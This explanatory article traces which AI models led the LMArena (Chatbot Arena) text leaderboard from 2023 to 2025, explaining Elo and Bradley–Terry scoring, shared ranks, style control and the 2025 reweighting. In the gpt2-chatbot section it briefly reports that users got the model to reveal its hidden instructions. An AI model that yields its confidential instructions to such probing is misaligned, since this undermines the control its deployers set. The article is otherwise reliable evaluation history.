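# Which models led the LMArena (Chatbot Arena) leaderboard, 2023–2025

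## How the leaderboard decides which model is first

The Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by users' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into a score for each model. The site has separate lists for images, video, web programming and other uses. People who call a model "number one" usually mean that it leads the text leaderboard, the site's overall ranking for written conversation.

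LMSYS, a university-based research group, opened the site as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023 and ran it with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. In April 2025 the team announced that it was forming a company around the platform, by then called LMArena. The company shortened the name to Arena in January 2026.

By March 2024 LMSYS (2024) had collected more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had more than a million visitors and that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers were working with it to add their latest models. The meaning of first place kept changing between 2023 and 2025, as the operators changed which votes counted, how votes became scores, how the table showed ties, and whether the ranking corrected for how answers looked.

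### A battle, step by step

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) described the basic procedure when the site opened. The user enters a prompt on any subject, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user can vote for one answer or a tie right away, or continue the conversation with both models first. The names appear only after the vote. The user can then keep chatting, but nothing after that point counts toward the ranking.

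Anonymity matters because a voter who knew which company had produced an answer might vote for the company. Some users try to get around it by asking the models to identify themselves. In July 2025 the operators strengthened a filter that discards votes from such conversations, which make up less than 4% of all votes according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). They also strengthened a second filter, which reduces the number of repeated prompts and removes around 10% of votes.

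The site picks models at random, but not always with equal odds. At first, LMSYS paired models that it expected to be close in strength. It later gave every model equal odds. By 2025 the site was showing the strongest models more often so that users would get better answers, as Arena explained in a reply to critics that year.

### From votes to a score

An Arena score means nothing by itself. The gap between two scores is what carries information, through a formula that LMSYS took over from chess:

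P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. If A leads by 2 points, the exponent is −2/400, ten to that power is about 0.989, and A's chance of winning is 50.3%. A 17-point lead gives 52.4%, and a 100-point lead gives 64%. So a model 100 points ahead of its nearest rival should still lose about 36 in 100 battles against it, if ties count as half a win.

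Small gaps take many votes to detect. If only direct battles between A and B counted, distinguishing a 2-point lead from an even match at the usual 95% standard would take about 115,000 battles. A 17-point lead would take about 1,600, and a 100-point lead about 50. In practice fewer are needed, because battles against third models also provide information about A and B, but a 2-point lead remains very hard to establish.

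The 400-point scale belongs to the Elo system, the standard rating method in chess, and at first LMSYS used Elo's way of updating scores as well. After each battle the winner takes points from the loser:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss), E_A is the chance the formula gave A beforehand, and K is a chosen constant. When two equally rated models meet, the winner gains and the loser drops 16 points if K is 32, but only 2 if K is 4. A large K lets new models climb quickly but makes the rankings less stable. The choice of K is one reason rankings can depend on how a site implements its system, a point that Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) makes about the Arena's early method.

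Elo updating also gives recent games more weight than old ones, which suits chess players because their skill changes. It is a poor fit for language models, since a given version mostly stays the same, and LMSYS had the complete record of battles anyway. LMSYS had tried to steady the scores by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders, but the resulting confidence intervals (the ranges that probably contain the true scores) were too wide.

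So in December 2023, LMSYS announced in a *Chatbot Arena* update that it was moving to the Bradley–Terry model. This model keeps the formula for win probability above, but instead of updating scores after each game, it calculates them all at once, choosing the scores that make the recorded results most probable. The order of votes no longer matters, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The rankings hardly changed, but the confidence intervals now gave a better picture of how uncertain each score was.

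### How models come to share first place

For most of the period, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own, so the rank column did not simply follow the scores. Arena later formally defined this as the best rank a model could have. The example accompanying LMArena's published ranking code uses 95% intervals.

Four invented models show how the rule works.

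| Model | Score | Interval | Rank under the old rule | Rank by score alone | Range of possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1300 | 1294–1306 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 1292 | 1287–1297 | 1 | 2 | 1–4 |
| C | 1285 | 1280–1290 | 2 | 3 | 2–4 |
| D | 1283 | 1269–1297 | 1 | 4 | 1–4 |

B's interval overlaps A's, so no model is clearly better than B, and both rank first. A's interval lies wholly above C's, so C ranks second. D has the lowest score of the four but also ranks first, because it has had few votes and its interval stretches up to 1297. A shared first place could therefore mean that two well-tested models were nearly equal, or that one of them had too few votes for a precise score.

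In its reply to critics, Arena discussed a developer that had entered the same model twice. The model scored 1069 one time and 1054 the other. Both intervals were wide, roughly 20 points or more on either side, and Arena called the difference ordinary statistical noise. A 15-point lead on that many votes can therefore be due to noise alone.

On 14 November 2025 the operators changed how the leaderboard displays ranks. Each model now has its own rank, based only on its score, and a separate rank spread shows the range of ranks that the intervals allow. The scores and intervals did not change. A model can now be listed alone in first place with a one-point lead, and a reader has to check the rank spread to see whether it is tied with others.

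### Style control

People vote on whole answers, and they may like an answer for its length or headings as much as for its content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) addressed this issue. Users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low, when their own experience suggested otherwise.

The remedy, style control, adds four measurements to each battle: the length of the answers in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the number of headers, of bold passages and of lists. For each feature LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then count as nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart at 0.33. After a further normalisation, these figures go into the same regression that produces the scores:

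log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (style coefficients × style differences)

The fit estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. The coefficients capture the part of a model's success associated with long or heavily formatted answers, and the model's score reflects the rest.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, one unit of normalised length difference would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to about 43 Arena points. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain lists.

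OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest ranked first with or without the correction. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. In the separate ranking for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

Whether the corrected ranking is fairer depends on why people prefer long answers. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may well be more accurate too, and style control would then remove some of the credit for accuracy along with the credit for length. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

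Style control was introduced as an alternative view and later became the default, probably before 14 July 2025, since the changelog goes back to that date and has no entry for the switch. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy from 25 June 2025, still puts the plain rank first and the style-controlled rank in a second column, though an outside copy may not follow the site's own default. On 26 August 2025 the operators made an exception for their list of search-assisted models, which they set to the plain method because style worked differently there. This suggests that style control was by then the default elsewhere. A claim to first place from 2024 therefore normally refers to the plain ranking, and one from autumn 2025 to the style-controlled ranking. A claim from mid-2025 could refer to either.

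### The reweighting of July 2025

New models have few votes, retired models no longer receive any, and the site shows strong models more often than weak ones. Without a correction, the models with the most battles would dominate the fit. LMSYS was already correcting for this in 2024, and on 23 July 2025 the operators introduced a stronger correction, which weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that kind of battle appears.

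Giving rare battles more weight made the rankings less precise. The results depend more on a smaller number of votes, so the confidence intervals are wider and overlap more. The operators therefore warned that the new rankings would have more ties. A model that was alone in first place in early July could be sharing the position by the end of the month, even if people voted the same way. The same update also replaced the old method of computing intervals, which resampled the votes many times, with a direct formula, but this made almost no difference to the intervals.

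### Why scores from different dates do not compare

The formula predicts win rates only from scores in the same snapshot. If one year's leader scored 1,250 and a later year's leader scored 1,450, it doesn't follow that the newer model would win 76% of battles between them. For each new snapshot, LMArena refits all the scores to a larger body of votes, with new opponents and sometimes under new rules. The voters and their questions also change. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a study of 140,000 conversations, examines in particular how the data shifted between April and July 2025.

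In December 2023, LMSYS stopped pooling the versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 under one name because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a model does not change. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Users may have preferred the March version, but it had left the site on 27 June. LMSYS thought it equally possible that the site's users had changed since then, or that the comparison was unfair because the March version had never faced models added later. It put the March version back into battles to find out.

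The average score of the top five rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 by 2026, in a chart that Arena presents as a picture of progress. Much of the rise must be real, because newer models do beat older ones in direct comparisons, but its exact size also reflects every change in method and audience over that period.

### The records of who led

LMSYS's own posts and announcements are the oldest evidence. They date from the time of the votes and usually explain what changed, but they appeared irregularly and tend to mention when a model took first place but not when it lost it. Dated snapshots fill some of the gaps, though a lead that lasted only a few days could fall between two of them. For instance, the update log of LMArena's *chatbot-arena-leaderboard* has entries labelled 1, 10, 15, 18 and 30 December 2024.

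In 2026 Arena released the history of its leaderboards as a public dataset. Every entry has a publication date, and the text leaderboard is included both with and without style control. In principle, the dataset shows which model was first on any date, but it has had faults. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the dataset, and a maintainer had to update the file by hand.

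The sources disagree more about 2023. An outside analysis of the dataset shows only open models, which anyone can download, in first place until December. LMSYS's posts show GPT-4, which is not open, in first place from May, when it joined the leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023).

The votes support the posts and show that GPT-4 was winning its battles in the first months. The March version of GPT-4 collected most of its votes before it left the site in June 2023. When LMSYS recalculated the ratings from the whole voting record in December, it still scored 1201, nearly 100 points above the best open model.

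The reason the dataset gives a different picture is uncertain, and Arena's announcement of the release doesn't explain it. Early snapshots may be missing. The launch list of 3 May 2023 had only nine models, all open, with LMSYS's own chatbot, Vicuna-13B, first at 1,169. The top five on that list average 1,062, which fits the "little over 1,000" at which Arena's chart begins. If the next usable snapshot dates from December, carrying the last known leader forward would show Vicuna in first place for seven months. The old combined entry for GPT-4 may also have dropped out of the history when LMSYS split it into versions, which would leave open models first in snapshots that GPT-4 had actually led.

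## GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o: May 2023 to July 2024

OpenAI's models led the text leaderboard for nearly all of its first fifteen months. The exceptions were LMSYS's own chatbot, which led for the opening week, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which led for 16 days in spring 2024. The win rates in the table are calculated from the margins using the Elo formula.

| Date | New leader | Developer | Score | Margin over runner-up | Implied win rate |
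|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | 1169 | 87 (Koala-13B) | 62% |
| About 10 May 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 1274 | 50 (Claude-v1) | 57% |
| 17 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1217 (in December) | 16 (March version of GPT-4) | 52% |
| 26 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1253 | 2 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 50.3% |
| 11 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, April version | OpenAI | – | – (Claude 3 Opus) | – |
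| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1285 (in September) | About 50 in early results, less on the public list (GPT-4 Turbo) | 57% in early results |

### Vicuna's week

The first ranking was based on only 4,700 votes. LMSYS, which ran the leaderboard, had also built the top model, Vicuna-13B, by further training Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared. *Chatbot Arena* explains that LMSYS also used its own benchmark results to choose the early pairings. But voters did not know which model was which, and LMSYS published the votes and the calculation so that anyone could check the ranking.

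The bigger problem was that the ranking omitted GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude, which had only just entered battles when it came out. They were included a week later. Based on 13,000 votes, GPT-4 scored 1274, Anthropic's Claude-v1 scored 1224, and GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 1155. Vicuna dropped to fourth with 1083. The model had not changed, but its score fell 86 points because it now faced stronger opponents.

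LMSYS reported that GPT-4 won 82% of its untied battles against Vicuna and 79% against GPT-3.5-turbo, but only 34 of 66 against Claude. That is 52%, while a 50-point lead implies 57%. The difference is consistent with chance, since a win rate from only 66 battles could easily be off by 12 percentage points. GPT-4 owed its lead to how heavily it beat the weaker models, and its battles with Claude didn't show which of the two users preferred.

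### GPT-4 and its versions

GPT-4 stayed ahead as votes accumulated. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) gives it a rating of 1225, 30 points above Claude-v1, based on 27,000 votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) shows a lead of 49 points by 19 June, based on 42,000 votes.

LMSYS warned in May 2023 that casual users ask few hard questions and often cannot judge the answers to them, which limits what their votes can measure. It also said that users penalize a refusal more than a subtle mistake. Google's PaLM 2, then in sixth place, had lost about a fifth of its battles because it declined to answer.

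Partly for this reason, LMSYS introduced a second test in June, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10, GPT-3.5-turbo 7.94 and Claude-v1 7.90. Arena users also ranked GPT-4 first, but they clearly preferred Claude to GPT-3.5-turbo for second place. However, GPT-4 was grading its own answers, and a known weakness of AI judges, according to LMSYS, is that they prefer their own answers.

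On 17 November 2023, LMSYS announced that another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, had taken first place, based on a little over 2,500 votes. LunarCrush's *lmarena.ai (formerly lmsys.org)* reproduces the announcement, which was posted on X. The post said that GPT-4 Turbo had overtaken GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4 had held first place since May.

In December LMSYS separated the votes for GPT-4's two versions. The new leader, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 1217, which was 64 points ahead of the June version of GPT-4 but only 16 ahead of the March version. LMSYS could not yet say whether users really preferred the March version or the comparison was skewed. *Chatbot Arena* noted that GPT-3.5-turbo's score did not fall after the same change of version, going from 1106 to 1112.

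The March version was still doing well in its first 1,000 votes after returning to the site. By late March 2024 it had a total of 33,499 votes and a score of 1185, against 1158 for the June version. The gap had shrunk from 49 points to 27, which is still far too large to be noise with so many votes, so users probably did prefer the older version. The gap may have shrunk because the March version now faced newer opponents it had missed, or because the audience had changed.

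Some users couldn't understand why GPT-4 Turbo was first. In *How does GPT-4 Turbo do so well?*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, endolith wrote that people widely considered it worse than GPT-4 in daily use because it was vaguer, lazier and tended to ignore standing instructions. Not everyone in the thread agreed. endolith guessed that people don't bring their most elaborate tasks to the Arena because they will probably get two bad answers, and that long conversations are awkward there because the two models' replies soon diverge. endolith checked the public data and found that the vast majority of conversations had a single turn. Consistent with this, LMSYS later reported that only 14% of votes in June 2024 came from conversations with more than one turn. GPT-4 Turbo may well have been the best at answering one-off questions and still have disappointed people who used it all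 day.

### Claude 3 Opus leads by two points

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in early March 2024, and the largest, Opus, entered battles on 4 March. Three days later LMSYS called it the first model to rival GPT-4 Turbo. On 26 March, after an update with more than 70,000 new votes, Opus was at the top. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reproduced the list:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
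|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3 Opus | 1253 | 33,250 |
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo (November version) | 1251 | 54,141 |
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo (January version) | 1248 | 34,825 |
| 4 | Gemini Pro | 1203 | 12,476 |
| 4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1198 | 32,761 |
| 6 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 1185 | 33,499 |
| 7 | Claude 3 Haiku | 1179 | 18,776 |
| 8 | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1158 | 51,860 |

Three models shared first place, but Tom's Guide reported that Opus had pushed GPT-4 into second, adding that the scores were very close. Jeffrey (2024) also led with the change of leader in TechSpot's *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark*, but wrote that the margin of error made it a three-way tie.

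Opus led by two points, but a score based on about 33,000 votes is uncertain by roughly four points in either direction. Confirming a two-point lead from direct matchups alone would take more than three times as many battles as Opus had played against all opponents combined. Opus and the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo were clearly well ahead of every other model. The lowest-scoring of the three was 45 points above Gemini Pro, which corresponds to winning 56% of battles against it.

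The best-known reaction was the headline of Benj Edwards's Ars Technica article, which began "The king is dead". Edwards quoted the software developer Simon Willison, who repeated the remarks on his own site in *The king is dead* (Willison, 2024). Willison found it reassuring that the best available models, Opus for advanced tasks and Haiku for low-cost ones, no longer came from OpenAI. But he noted that GPT-4 was over a year old and that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up".

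"Catch up" describes the result better than the headline does, because the votes showed that OpenAI no longer led alone, but not that Opus was better than GPT-4 Turbo. The year in Willison's remark can also mislead, because the name GPT-4 covered several models. Opus had caught up with a GPT-4 Turbo that was less than five months old. Opus was 68 points above the GPT-4 of March 2023, so it would win about 60% of battles against that model.

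Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest Claude 3 model, scored between the two original versions of GPT-4 and cost about a tenth as much to use, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024).

### GPT-4 Turbo returns

Tom's Guide and Jeffrey both expected Opus to lose the lead soon, amid rumours of GPT-5. OpenAI instead released an update to GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April, and on 11 April LMSYS announced that the model had retaken first place, based on more than 8,000 votes, and was particularly strong in coding and reasoning.

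ZDNET's *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the 'best AI model' crown from Anthropic's Claude 3* (2024) reported that the new GPT-4 Turbo led as of 13 April, followed by Opus and then the November version of GPT-4 Turbo. Its headline crowned a winner, as headlines about Opus had two weeks earlier. The article printed no scores, so readers could not tell whether the lead was larger than Anthropic's two-point lead had been.

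The same announcement introduced separate rankings by type of question. The Decoder reported that Opus still led on prompts of more than 500 tokens, ahead of the new GPT-4 Turbo. Opus had lost that lead by 23 April, when LMSYS placed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro joint first with GPT-4 Turbo on long prompts and second overall.

### From gpt2-chatbot to GPT-4o

In late April 2024, an unknown model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the site. Its name recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, but its answers were far too good to come from that model. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, Willison (2024) judged on 29 April that they matched GPT-4 Turbo's and were sometimes better. Users had got the model to reveal what seemed to be its hidden instructions, which described it as ChatGPT, built by OpenAI on the GPT-4 architecture. Willison pointed out that such text might not be true. He guessed that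 the model was a preview of something like GPT-4.5.

Others were more excited. Gizmodo collected users' claims that the model had nearly cloned Flappy Bird and had solved an International Mathematical Olympiad problem at the first attempt, along with long arguments over whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had made it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the speculation by posting that he had "a soft spot for gpt2". Two days later he told a Harvard audience that the model was not GPT-4.5, according to Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024).

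LMSYS took the model offline on 30 April because of the traffic. It said it had tested unreleased models for several developers before, and that it kept them off the leaderboard until they were public. Two variants, im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot and im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot, appeared the following week. Gizmodo noted that Altman had posted the first name a day before they went online.

An error message confirmed that gpt2-chatbot was an OpenAI model. A user had sent too many requests, and the reply exposed details of OpenAI's API, according to Willison (2024) in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*. By then, people could no longer pick the model from a menu and had to wait for it to come up in a battle.

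On 13 May OpenAI released the model as GPT-4o. The same day LMSYS announced that the gpt2-chatbots had beaten every other model by about 50 points, and by about 100 in coding. It said the figures came from an internal screenshot and that the public version had only just entered battles.

GPT-4o's lead was smaller when it reached the public list. Synthedia's *Accolades for OpenAI's GPT-4o Are Rising* describes it as "just ahead" of the April version of GPT-4 Turbo. In the OpenAI forum thread *List of fresh gpt-4o benchmarks, please add*, a user complained of a "huge drop" from the score in the company's first post and took it as a warning against relying on the leaderboard. By September, GPT-4o's score was 1285 (±3) after 90,695 votes, according to a table preserved in Klu's *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?*

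It is unclear why the lead shrank. Early scores are based on fewer votes, and a company is more likely to publicise one that happens to be high. The early voters were also unusual. Many had come to the site to find this particular model and had been trading tips on how to recognise it, so some may have known which model they were voting for.

The test models led in results that LMSYS shared with the developer and published on release day. Synthedia also wrote that each model had quickly risen to the top of the leaderboard before LMSYS removed it, but given LMSYS's rule, that can't be literally true of the public list.

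The rules for testing unreleased models gave developers an advantage. In the version of 31 May 2024, LMSYS promised to send the developer its model's score privately, with a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and let the developer withdraw the model at any time. OpenAI could therefore know before the launch that its model would probably lead, and a company with a disappointing result could keep quiet about it. By the end of July, NVIDIA had also tested a model before release, as "june-chatbot", Google had tested its Gemma 2 models as "late-june-chatbots", and OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mini as "upcoming-gpt-mini".

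GPT-4o was still first when Google's updated Gemini 1.5 Pro took second place on 28 May, and LMSYS described Gemini as closing in.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. Four days later LMSYS announced that the model ranked second overall and first in two categories, coding and hard prompts (complex and specific problems). VentureBeat described the category wins as a surge to the top, but said that GPT-4o still led the overall ranking.

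Sonnet also tied with GPT-4o for first place in multi-turn conversations at the end of June and in instruction following in July. On the new list for questions about images, LMSYS (2024) ranked GPT-4o first with a score of 1226 and Sonnet second with 1209, a gap that implies a 52% win rate for GPT-4o.

In LMSYS's rankings of late August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was behind two versions of GPT-4o, with or without style control. Some later accounts nevertheless credit it with a long spell in first place overall. Dataku's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still #1 on Chatbot Arena. For how long?* (2025), an anonymous blog post, claims that the model had led since its launch in June and that in February 2025 it had been first for six months. Both claims contradict the August rankings, and they are inconsistent with each other because June to February is eight months.

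Dataku's list of earlier leaders is no more reliable. It dates GPT-4's lead from March 2023, before the Arena existed, and GPT-4 Turbo's from August, three months before that model came out. It also shows Claude 3 Opus leading for about three months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced it. Opus had lost the lead to GPT-4 Turbo after 16 days, more than two months before Sonnet was released.

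## Google, OpenAI and xAI trade first place: August 2024 to early March 2025

No Google model had led the text leaderboard before August 2024. Over the next seven months, Google, OpenAI and xAI took or shared first place a total of eleven times.

| Date | New leader | Developer | Score | Margin over runner-up | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro Experimental 0801 | Google | 1300 | 14 (GPT-4o) | 52% |
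| 14 August 2024 | GPT-4o, August version | OpenAI | 1314 | 17 (Gemini 1.5 Pro Experimental) | 52% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 1355 | 31 at most | 54% at most |
| By 14 November 2024 | GPT-4o, September version | OpenAI | 1338 (undated) | – | – |
| 14 November 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1114 | Google | 1344 | Shared with GPT-4o | – |
| 20 November 2024 | GPT-4o, November version | OpenAI | 1361 | 17 (Gemini-Exp-1114) | 52% |
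| 21 November 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1121 | Google | About 1364 | Shared with GPT-4o | – |
| 6 December 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1206 | Google | – | – | – |
| 21 January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January version | Google | 1385 (in February) | – | – |
| About 18 February 2025 | Grok 3, early version | xAI | 1402 | 17 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | 52% |
| 3 March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | – | Shared with Grok 3 | – |

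The win rates again come from the margins, and a dash marks a figure that the announcements and press reports did not give.

### Google leads for two weeks

On 1 August 2024, LMSYS announced that an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had taken first place with a score of 1300, based on 12,000 votes. GPT-4o, the leader since May, had 1286. With that many votes, each score is uncertain by only about five points, so Google held first place without a tie. But the model ranked third to fifth in coding.

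A week later, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) told developers in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* that the model ranked first for text and multimodal queries (those that include images). They said Google had raised the limits on how much people could test it because the response had been so strong. Google cited its lead again at its Made by Google product event in mid-August.

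OpenAI took first place back the next day. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024), an updated GPT-4o scored 1314, while Gemini had fallen to 1297. OpenAI had tested the update in battles for a week as "anonymous-chatbot", collecting more than 11,000 votes. It had also tested the original GPT-4o under code names that spring.

GPT-4o probably led alone. Neowin's *OpenAI's new chatgpt-4o-latest model re-claims the No.1 position* (2024) lists its overall rank as 1 but its mathematics rank as 1–2, which indicates a tie. It also ranked first in coding, where it scored more than 30 points above the May version.

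### o1-preview leads on fewer than 3,000 votes

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Both models work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Scale AI, a company that runs its own model rankings, reported that o1-preview entered the text leaderboard in first place with a score of 1355. o1-mini tied for second, and GPT-4o was third with 1324.

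The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena* warned that the small number of votes, just under 3,000 per model, could distort the result. A score based on 3,000 votes is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. By mid-November o1-preview was below 1344, at least 11 points lower than its first score. Scores from different snapshots are only loosely comparable, but o1-preview's first score was probably somewhat too high.

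The Decoder also pointed out that many tasks need no complex reasoning and that a quick answer from GPT-4o is sometimes enough, which may help explain why GPT-4o returned to first place. *LMSYS Chatbot Arena ELO Scores* (mathewhe, 2025), a copy of the leaderboard data, lists the September version of GPT-4o first in an example entry, with a score of 1338 (+3/−5) after 24,135 votes but no date. The rank is the best that the confidence intervals allow, so o1-preview could have been sharing first place at the time.

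GPT-4o had returned to the top by 14 November, when Google caught up with it. It could have done so in any of the seven entries in LMArena's update log labelled between 27 September and 12 November.

### Three announcements in eight days

Google's Gemini-Exp-1114 scored 1344 after a week of testing and more than 6,000 votes, up from the previous Gemini model's 1301. It shared first place with the September version of GPT-4o. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* reported that Gemini won 50% of its direct battles against that GPT-4o version, 56% against o1-preview and 62% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

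Several headlines nevertheless announced a winner. Neowin ran *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model*, but its article reported that the two were joint first. Tom's Guide ran *Google drops new Gemini model and it goes straight to the top*, but its article said Gemini had "matched" GPT-4o.

On 20 November OpenAI released another GPT-4o update, which it had again tested for a week as "anonymous-chatbot". Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024) gives the model's score as 1361, based on about 8,000 votes. That was 17 points above Gemini's score six days earlier. With so few votes for either model, a 17-point gap is barely enough to keep their confidence intervals from overlapping.

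GPT-4o's largest reported gain was in creative writing, where its score rose from 1365 to 1402. OpenAI had advertised this improvement, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT a major 'creativity' upgrade* (2024) noted that the company had said little else about the update.

GPT-4o held first place alone for about a day. On 21 November Google released Gemini-Exp-1121, which scored 20 points more than its predecessor and tied with GPT-4o. Willison (2024), in *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121*, wrote that Gemini took the top spot, lost it to OpenAI and then held it again, but did not mention that Google shared first place both times.

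The timing makes it doubtful that OpenAI's update was mainly intended to take first place from Gemini-Exp-1114, as the newsletter What's brewing in AI (2024) suggested. If OpenAI had been testing the update for a week, it had the model in battles by about 13 November, before Google's result was public. OpenAI may have picked the release date with Google in mind, but it can't have built the model in response. Google had a score for Gemini-Exp-1121 one day after OpenAI's announcement, so it must already have been collecting votes.

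### What "experimental" meant

People could try Google's experimental Gemini models but were not supposed to build products on them. Google offered them through its API and AI Studio, its website for developers. Analytics India Magazine (2024) described Gemini-Exp-1121 as intended mainly for testing and feedback. According to Willison (2025), in *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”*, the two November models accepted only 32,000 tokens of input, far less than the rest of the Gemini family. Someone who read that Google was first and then opened the ordinary Gemini app might not have been using the top-ranked model.

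OpenAI's leading models were easier for the public to reach. The name chatgpt-4o-latest referred to whichever version of GPT-4o was running in ChatGPT, and the August version ran there for about a week before OpenAI offered it to developers. OpenAI intended chatgpt-4o-latest for research and evaluation, and recommended a fixed version for most software. In March 2025 Willison called chatgpt-4o-latest risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. The leaderboard avoided this problem by listing each version separately with its date.

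Both companies could release updates days apart because neither had promised developers that these models would stay the same. The updates may also have required relatively little new training. The September and November versions of GPT-4o both had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, which suggests that OpenAI refined an existing model rather than training a new one from scratch. The companies also tested models privately before release, so a new model could have thousands of votes on its first day. Critics attacked this practice in 2025.

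### Google stays ahead through the winter

On 6 December 2024, Google released Gemini-Exp-1206. Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024) reported that it ranked first overall and tied with OpenAI's o1 in coding. Willison also found it in first place that day. Neither mentioned a tie for first overall, so Google probably led alone, but neither gave scores to confirm this. Neowin's article leaves Gemini-Exp-1121 out of its account of the November exchange, which makes it look as if OpenAI had led alone until December.

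Google's next leader was a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Google introduced it in December and updated it on 21 January 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* (2025) reported that the update put the model in first place, with a score 17 points higher than the December version's.

It is less clear whether the December version ever led. The January version scored 1385 in mid-February, which would put the December version at about 1368. That is slightly above the November leaders' scores, so the December version may well have shared first place with Gemini-Exp-1206.

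Style control adjusts the ranking for length and formatting, so a lower rank under it means that length or formatting had helped the model. The Decoder instead described style control as how the model formats its outputs, and wrote that the January version still needed work on it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the full o1

The full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, apparently never led the plain ranking. It scored 1352 in January and 1353 in February, about 30 points below Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

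DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. According to AI Code to Success's article *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*, R1 scored 1357 on 24 January, ranking third overall and tying with o1 for first with style control. The article misprints the year as 2024.

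R1 also narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which uses data from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, shows the best American model 103 points ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 23 points ahead in February 2025. Those leads correspond to win rates of 64% and 53% for the American model. The 23-point lead probably predates Grok 3, whose score of 1402 was 45 points above R1's January score.

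The leaders with and without style control were often different:

| Date | First in the plain ranking | First with style control |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1114 and GPT-4o (September version) | o1-preview, according to Neowin |
| 20 November 2024 | GPT-4o (November version) | GPT-4o (November version) |
| 21 November 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1121 and GPT-4o (November version) | Probably GPT-4o, with Gemini-Exp-1121 second |
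| 6 December 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1206 | Gemini-Exp-1206 |
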